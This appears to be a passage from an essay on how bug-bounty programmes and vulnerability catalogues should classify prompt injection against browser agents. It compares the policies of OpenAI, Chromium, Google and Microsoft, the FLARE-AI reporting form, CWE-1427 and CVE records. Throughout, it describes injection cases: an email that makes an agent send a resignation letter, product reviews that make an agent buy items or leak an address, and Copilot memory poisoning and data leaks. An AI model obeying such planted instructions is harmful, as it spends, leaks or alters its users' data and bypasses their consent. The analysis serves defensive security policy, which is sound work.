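Piao and colleagues describe an "outcome-oriented" view, on which the way a system fails matters less than whether the failure violates a security property. On this view, if an injected command leaks sensitive data, it makes no difference whether the attacker injected it into a database or a language model. Piao and colleagues do not adopt this view, but Microsoft comes close to it. Microsoft rates an injection by what the attacker gains in its severity table, and Microsoft (2025) counts indirect prompt injection among the AI security vulnerabilities reported to it.

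Whether an attack reveals a browser vulnerability depends on how the harm happened as well as on the harm itself. If a user types her password into a fake bank site, the thief gets the same password that a browser flaw might have leaked, but Chromium would not call this a browser vulnerability because she gave the password away herself. That argument is much weaker when a browser agent types the password, because the vendor's own software gave it away.

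On the second view, susceptibility to manipulation is a property of the model that nobody can patch like an ordinary bug, so a report must show that the attacker crossed a boundary the vendor had promised to enforce. OpenAI reasoned this way when it wrote that model security issues were not standalone vulnerabilities, and Chromium takes a similar position on the guardrails around its models' output. Neither applies this view strictly, since OpenAI now pays for reliable injections that cause harm and Chromium may accept them.

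Longpre and colleagues take a third position, that AI flaws of every kind need a reporting channel. FLARE-AI, the open-source reporting system they built, accepts any flaw, which they define as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy related to safety, security or other undesirable effects. Reporters don't have to prove that a finding is a "vulnerability" before anyone will read it. They first answer a few classification questions, and the form then shows only the fields relevant to that kind of flaw.

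Under the outcome view, the leaked email address and the second shirt on the shopping page would qualify, but the false summary would not. Under the boundary view, the shirt could not be judged until someone established what the vendor had promised about confirmations. FLARE-AI would accept all three reports, though acceptance does not necessarily mean payment.

### A weakness with no complete fix

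The second position relies on the claim that nobody can remove the underlying weakness. David C wrote in a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on 8 December 2025 that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be". Two weeks later, OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which is about its own browser.

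OpenAI likens prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which suggests that it is a hazard of the web rather than a bug in the browser. David C compares the model to a confused deputy, a recognised type of software flaw. He also calls prompt injection a "class of vulnerability" in the same post in which he doubts that developers can ever eliminate it. So a problem can count as a vulnerability even if it has no complete fix. The lack of a fix mainly limits what a vendor can tell the person who reported the problem, since the vendor may only be able to make attacks less likely or less harmful.

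David C puts most weight on fixed rules outside the model that restrict what it can do. He cites a simple one from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a stranger's review, a shopping agent would have only the stranger's rights, so it could not spend the user's money. It could not buy even a shirt the user wanted, unless she approved the purchase or a component that had never seen the review took over. This makes the agent much less convenient, but it shows that a vendor can promise to limit what a model can do even if it can't fix the model.

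OpenAI considers deterministic guarantees against prompt injection "challenging" and has put much of its effort into finding attacks before outsiders do. It trained a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacking model generates an injection, tests it against a simulation of the agent, and revises the text based on the result before choosing a final version. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but an injection in an email in her inbox caused it to send her chief executive a resignation letter.

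After OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of attacks, the company retrained the agent against them and released the new version to all Atlas users. This looks a lot like a patch. Another attack of that class could still succeed, but the retraining weakens the argument that a vendor can do nothing useful with an injection report.

### Fifty wordings of one attack

One objection to paying for outcomes is that a researcher could reword one attack fifty times and claim fifty rewards. At OpenAI's maximum of $7,500 each, a single weakness would cost $375,000. Rewording is also easy. David C points out that an attack can be rephrased in infinite ways, and the adaptive tests of browser agents showed that software can do the rephrasing.

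Bounty programmes already have rules for counting related reports. In its Abuse VRP rules of March 2025, Google reserves the right to give several closely related reports a single reward, or to treat one report as several bugs. It is harder to decide which injection reports are closely related. Two crash reports are duplicates if the same code change fixes both, but often no code change fixes an injection. If the vendor counts the model's general susceptibility as the flaw, every injection report after the first is a duplicate, but if it counts each wording as a separate flaw, it could have to pay for an unlimited number of them.

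It would be more sensible to group reports by the protection that failed and what the attacker gained. Suppose two researchers write different product reviews that each make the agent buy a shirt without asking the user. They have found the same flaw, so only the first to report it should be paid. A third researcher gets the same purchase with text inside an image. If the vendor's filter checks only written text, this report exposes a separate gap and deserves its own reward. A fourth researcher, whose review makes the agent leak an email address but not buy anything, has probably found another flaw.

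This grouping depends on information that only the vendor has. An outsider can't see which filter missed the image or whether the vendor's own tests had found that gap, and Google pays nothing for issues it already knows about. Vendors could make refusals to pay easier to trust by publishing a general list of known attack classes, without working examples.

### Weaknesses that nobody reports

A strict boundary rule, by contrast, gives researchers little reason to report new ways of exploiting the model's known susceptibility, because the vendor rejects reports that do only that. Longpre's group blames hard-to-find reporting channels for a poor reporting culture, in which people post many jailbreaks on social media, "sometimes irresponsibly". An injection posted there reaches attackers at the same time as the vendor.

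Vendors can reply that they don't need to buy these reports because they can search for attacks themselves. OpenAI's automated attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's reasoning, and OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in external reports. The argument is reasonable for the kinds of attack a vendor thought to simulate, but weaker for routes that nobody inside the company considered. Three months after describing the system, OpenAI opened a bounty that pays outsiders for injections.

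Vendors already receive more poor reports than they can read, and accepting every kind of flaw would add to them. When Longpre and colleagues consulted experts, reporters wanted short forms, while recipients wanted enough detail to act on. FLARE-AI requires six fields and shows between 17 and 30 in total, depending on the flaw. The form for MITRE ATLAS, another reporting system in their survey, has 53 fields, and OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has seven. Better forms will help staff sort reports but not check them, because a chatbot can fill in a long form with invented answers as easily as a short one.

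The same injection may also work on several vendors' agents. At present the researcher has to report it to each of them, as Cato did with its link attack. With FLARE-AI, she can send one report to several developers and coordinators at once. More people then learn about an attack that nobody has fixed, but if she tells only one vendor, the others can't begin to protect their users. She can also download the report and decide who should see it.

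### Vendors that promise less

If only broken boundaries count as vulnerabilities, a vendor can have fewer of them by making fewer promises. Suppose two browsers' agents each buy a second shirt without asking the user. One vendor had promised that its agent would request confirmation before every purchase, while the other had warned only that its agent might make mistakes. Only the first vendor has a vulnerability and may owe a reward, even though the second vendor's users were no better protected.

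A defender of the boundary view can answer that a vendor shouldn't promise what it can't deliver. Parker's statement that Chrome's agent "will try to pause" before a purchase is less reassuring than a guarantee, but it is probably accurate. If Google had guaranteed a pause and the model had failed to pause before one purchase in a hundred, the guarantee would have misled users and led to many bug reports.

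This answer justifies making only modest promises about a model's judgement, but it doesn't justify relying on that judgement for a payment when ordinary code could block the payment until the user confirms it. David C similarly advises that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. On that advice, the vendor should restrict what the feature can do instead of limiting its promises about the model's judgement.

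Vendors could also judge a report by what a user would reasonably expect. Someone who has seen the agent ask for confirmation before four purchases will expect it to ask before the fifth, regardless of the documentation. Chrome already applies a similar standard to some flaws unrelated to AI.

### What Chrome decided about older flaws

Under Chrome's Safe Browsing rule, bypassing a warning is a security bug, but failing to flag a site is not. By the same logic, it is a security bug if an action goes ahead after Chrome's classifier has flagged the page, but not if the classifier misses a malicious review.

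The comparison fails in two ways. First, a user who reaches an unlisted phishing site can still notice that something is wrong, and the same-origin policy still protects her other accounts from that site's scripts. An agent that reads an undetected injection may already be signed in to those accounts. Second, adding a phishing site to the list keeps protecting users from that site, but blocking one malicious sentence doesn't block rewordings of it.

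The second precedent is the XSS Auditor, a filter that Chrome removed in version 78. It was meant to catch cross-site scripting attacks on badly written websites. Chromium describes it as "a best-effort second line of defense" and did not count bypasses of it as security bugs. An injection classifier is also a best-effort filter, so the same rule seems to apply.

The XSS Auditor, however, was a second line of defence against flaws in a website's code, which the site's owner was responsible for and could fix. A shop that publishes a customer's review has made no comparable mistake, because the text is harmless to human readers and becomes dangerous only when an agent obeys it. If the browser vendor also rejects the report, there may be nobody else to send it to.

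Chromium's rule on spoofing, in which a page imitates another site or part of the browser's interface, is the most useful of the three. A spoof counts as a security bug if there is evidence that attackers are using it to trick people, or if the researcher makes a convincing case that it would mislead a user into a decision with real security consequences. Chromium often asks what a "reasonable and prudent" user would do, meaning a non-expert who pays attention to the browser's security cues and takes basic precautions. If such a user would not be fooled, the spoof is out of scope.

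For an agent, this test can give opposite results depending on who the "user" is. Few sensible shoppers would buy a second shirt because a review told AI agents to do so, so if the test concerns a person reading the page, the attack is too crude to count. But the shopper delegated the reading to an agent, which followed an instruction she would have ignored, and that failure is worse the cruder the trick is.

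A fairer test would be whether the agent behaved as a reasonable and prudent person would have in its place. OpenAI has set itself a higher goal, that users should be able to trust its agent like "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". No vendor has adopted either standard in its bounty rules, and both would make many more reports valid. They would also be hard to apply to an attack that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, since prudent people make occasional mistakes too. But an agent's mistakes are easier to exploit at scale, because an attacker can show the same text to every copy of the model.

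Chromium's other condition for spoofs, evidence of real attacks, is easier to apply to prompt injection, but the FAQ's AI entries contain no equivalent. If criminals were already using an injection to steal from users, it would be strange to reject a report of it because the demonstration was incomplete.

Chromium also gives examples of spoofs that don't count as security vulnerabilities, such as convincing a user to follow an unexpected link or copy unexpected text to the clipboard. These actions are minor when a person takes them, because she still has to decide what to do next. An agent may continue on its own, and the address it visits or the text it pastes can contain the user's data.

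Several less prominent rulings have parallels as well:

| Chromium's ruling | Similar case for an agent | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| A memory bug is only a functional bug if a protection called MiraclePtr makes it impossible to exploit | The critic model vetoes an injected purchase | MiraclePtr blocks the exploit every time, while the critic may approve the same purchase on another attempt |
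| A gap in the list of sensitive files that Chrome keeps from websites is not a security bug | A bank is missing from the list of sites that need confirmation | The user picks the file herself, whereas the agent may choose the site |
| Revealing a password behind its dots is not a security bug, because it takes someone at the computer | An agent reads a password that the page displays as dots | A distant attacker could use an injection to make the agent read it |
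| Chrome wants reports of prompts that a user can accept by accident, with no opportunity to decide | A page gets a confirmation past the user before she can read it | The comparison mostly holds, but an agent might also accept the prompt without her |

The password ruling is the clearest example of an old answer that needs checking. Chromium's reasoning is sound as long as only a person at the keyboard can reveal a masked password. In the Washington tests, two agents could read masked passwords, so that assumption no longer holds for every browser.

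### How the public lists classify prompt injection

Besides the CVE catalogue, security staff rely on the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of the types of mistake that cause vulnerabilities. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the list, added a type for prompt injection in November 2024, after a submission from Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian.

MITRE's *CWE-1427* covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model cannot tell that data apart from the developer's instructions. MITRE classes it as a kind of command injection, related to SQL injection, and lets people cite it when recording real vulnerabilities. This supports the view that prompt injection belongs with older flaws. But MITRE adds a caution that matters for browsers. The root cause may be a different weakness if the prompt came from a third-party source that the product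 should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection", or if the concern is jailbreaking.

For a browser agent, the confused deputy, which has its own CWE entry, may be a better match than command injection. Developers who treat the flaw as command injection would look to clean the input, while those who treat it as a confused deputy would look to limit what the program will do at an untrusted party's request.

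MITRE rates cleaning the input as highly effective, which is hard to reconcile with David C's argument. The two disagree because cleaning works well when the input has a narrow format, which a browser can't require of every web page. In MITRE's first example, an application compares two CWE entries, and an attacker adds a request for a pirate poem to one of the entry numbers. The developer can stop this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits. In the second example, the developer tells the model to refuse requests for a secret token. MITRE considers the risk much smaller with this instruction, but also suggests keeping secrets out of the prompt as a safer design.

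A search found no policy from the CVE programme on when prompt injection qualifies, so the best guide is the CVE records. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 19 records that cite MITRE's category for prompt injection. The number of prompt injection flaws is probably higher, because a record's writer may cite a different weakness, such as the resulting data leak.

Two of these records show what has been enough for a CVE. In CVE-2024-3303, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue from GitLab, a platform for software projects, according to GCVE. This fits the outcome view because the attack could expose private data. CVE-2026-18733 concerns a set of agent tools from Amazon, where prompt injection could bypass the requirement that the user consent before the agent runs commands. That bypass means the record also fits the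 boundary view. The Amazon case closely resembles one in which a browser agent makes a payment without asking the user.

Copilot has had a CVE of this kind too, CVE-2026-24301, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported on the flaws behind it, called CoSnitch, another set that Varonis found. Microsoft patched the chain. In one part of CoSnitch, a web page that Copilot summarised could save the attacker's instructions in the user's permanent memory. This changed the victim's stored data, which is close to Google's definition of a rogue action, although a triager who looked only at the summary would have seen a content issue.

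Some of the most serious cases combine an unfixable weakness with fixable ones. In June 2026, Microsoft patched a flaw in the business version of Copilot that it had given its highest severity rating. Okemwa (2026) reports in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* that the flaw exposed company files and authentication codes. The attack began with a prompt in a link, but getting the model to follow the prompt was not enough to extract the data. According to a news report republished by SoylentNews, one of Copilot's protections took effect too late, and another allowed a Microsoft service that could pass the data on. Microsoft could fix both protections without making the model better at recognising an attacker's instructions.
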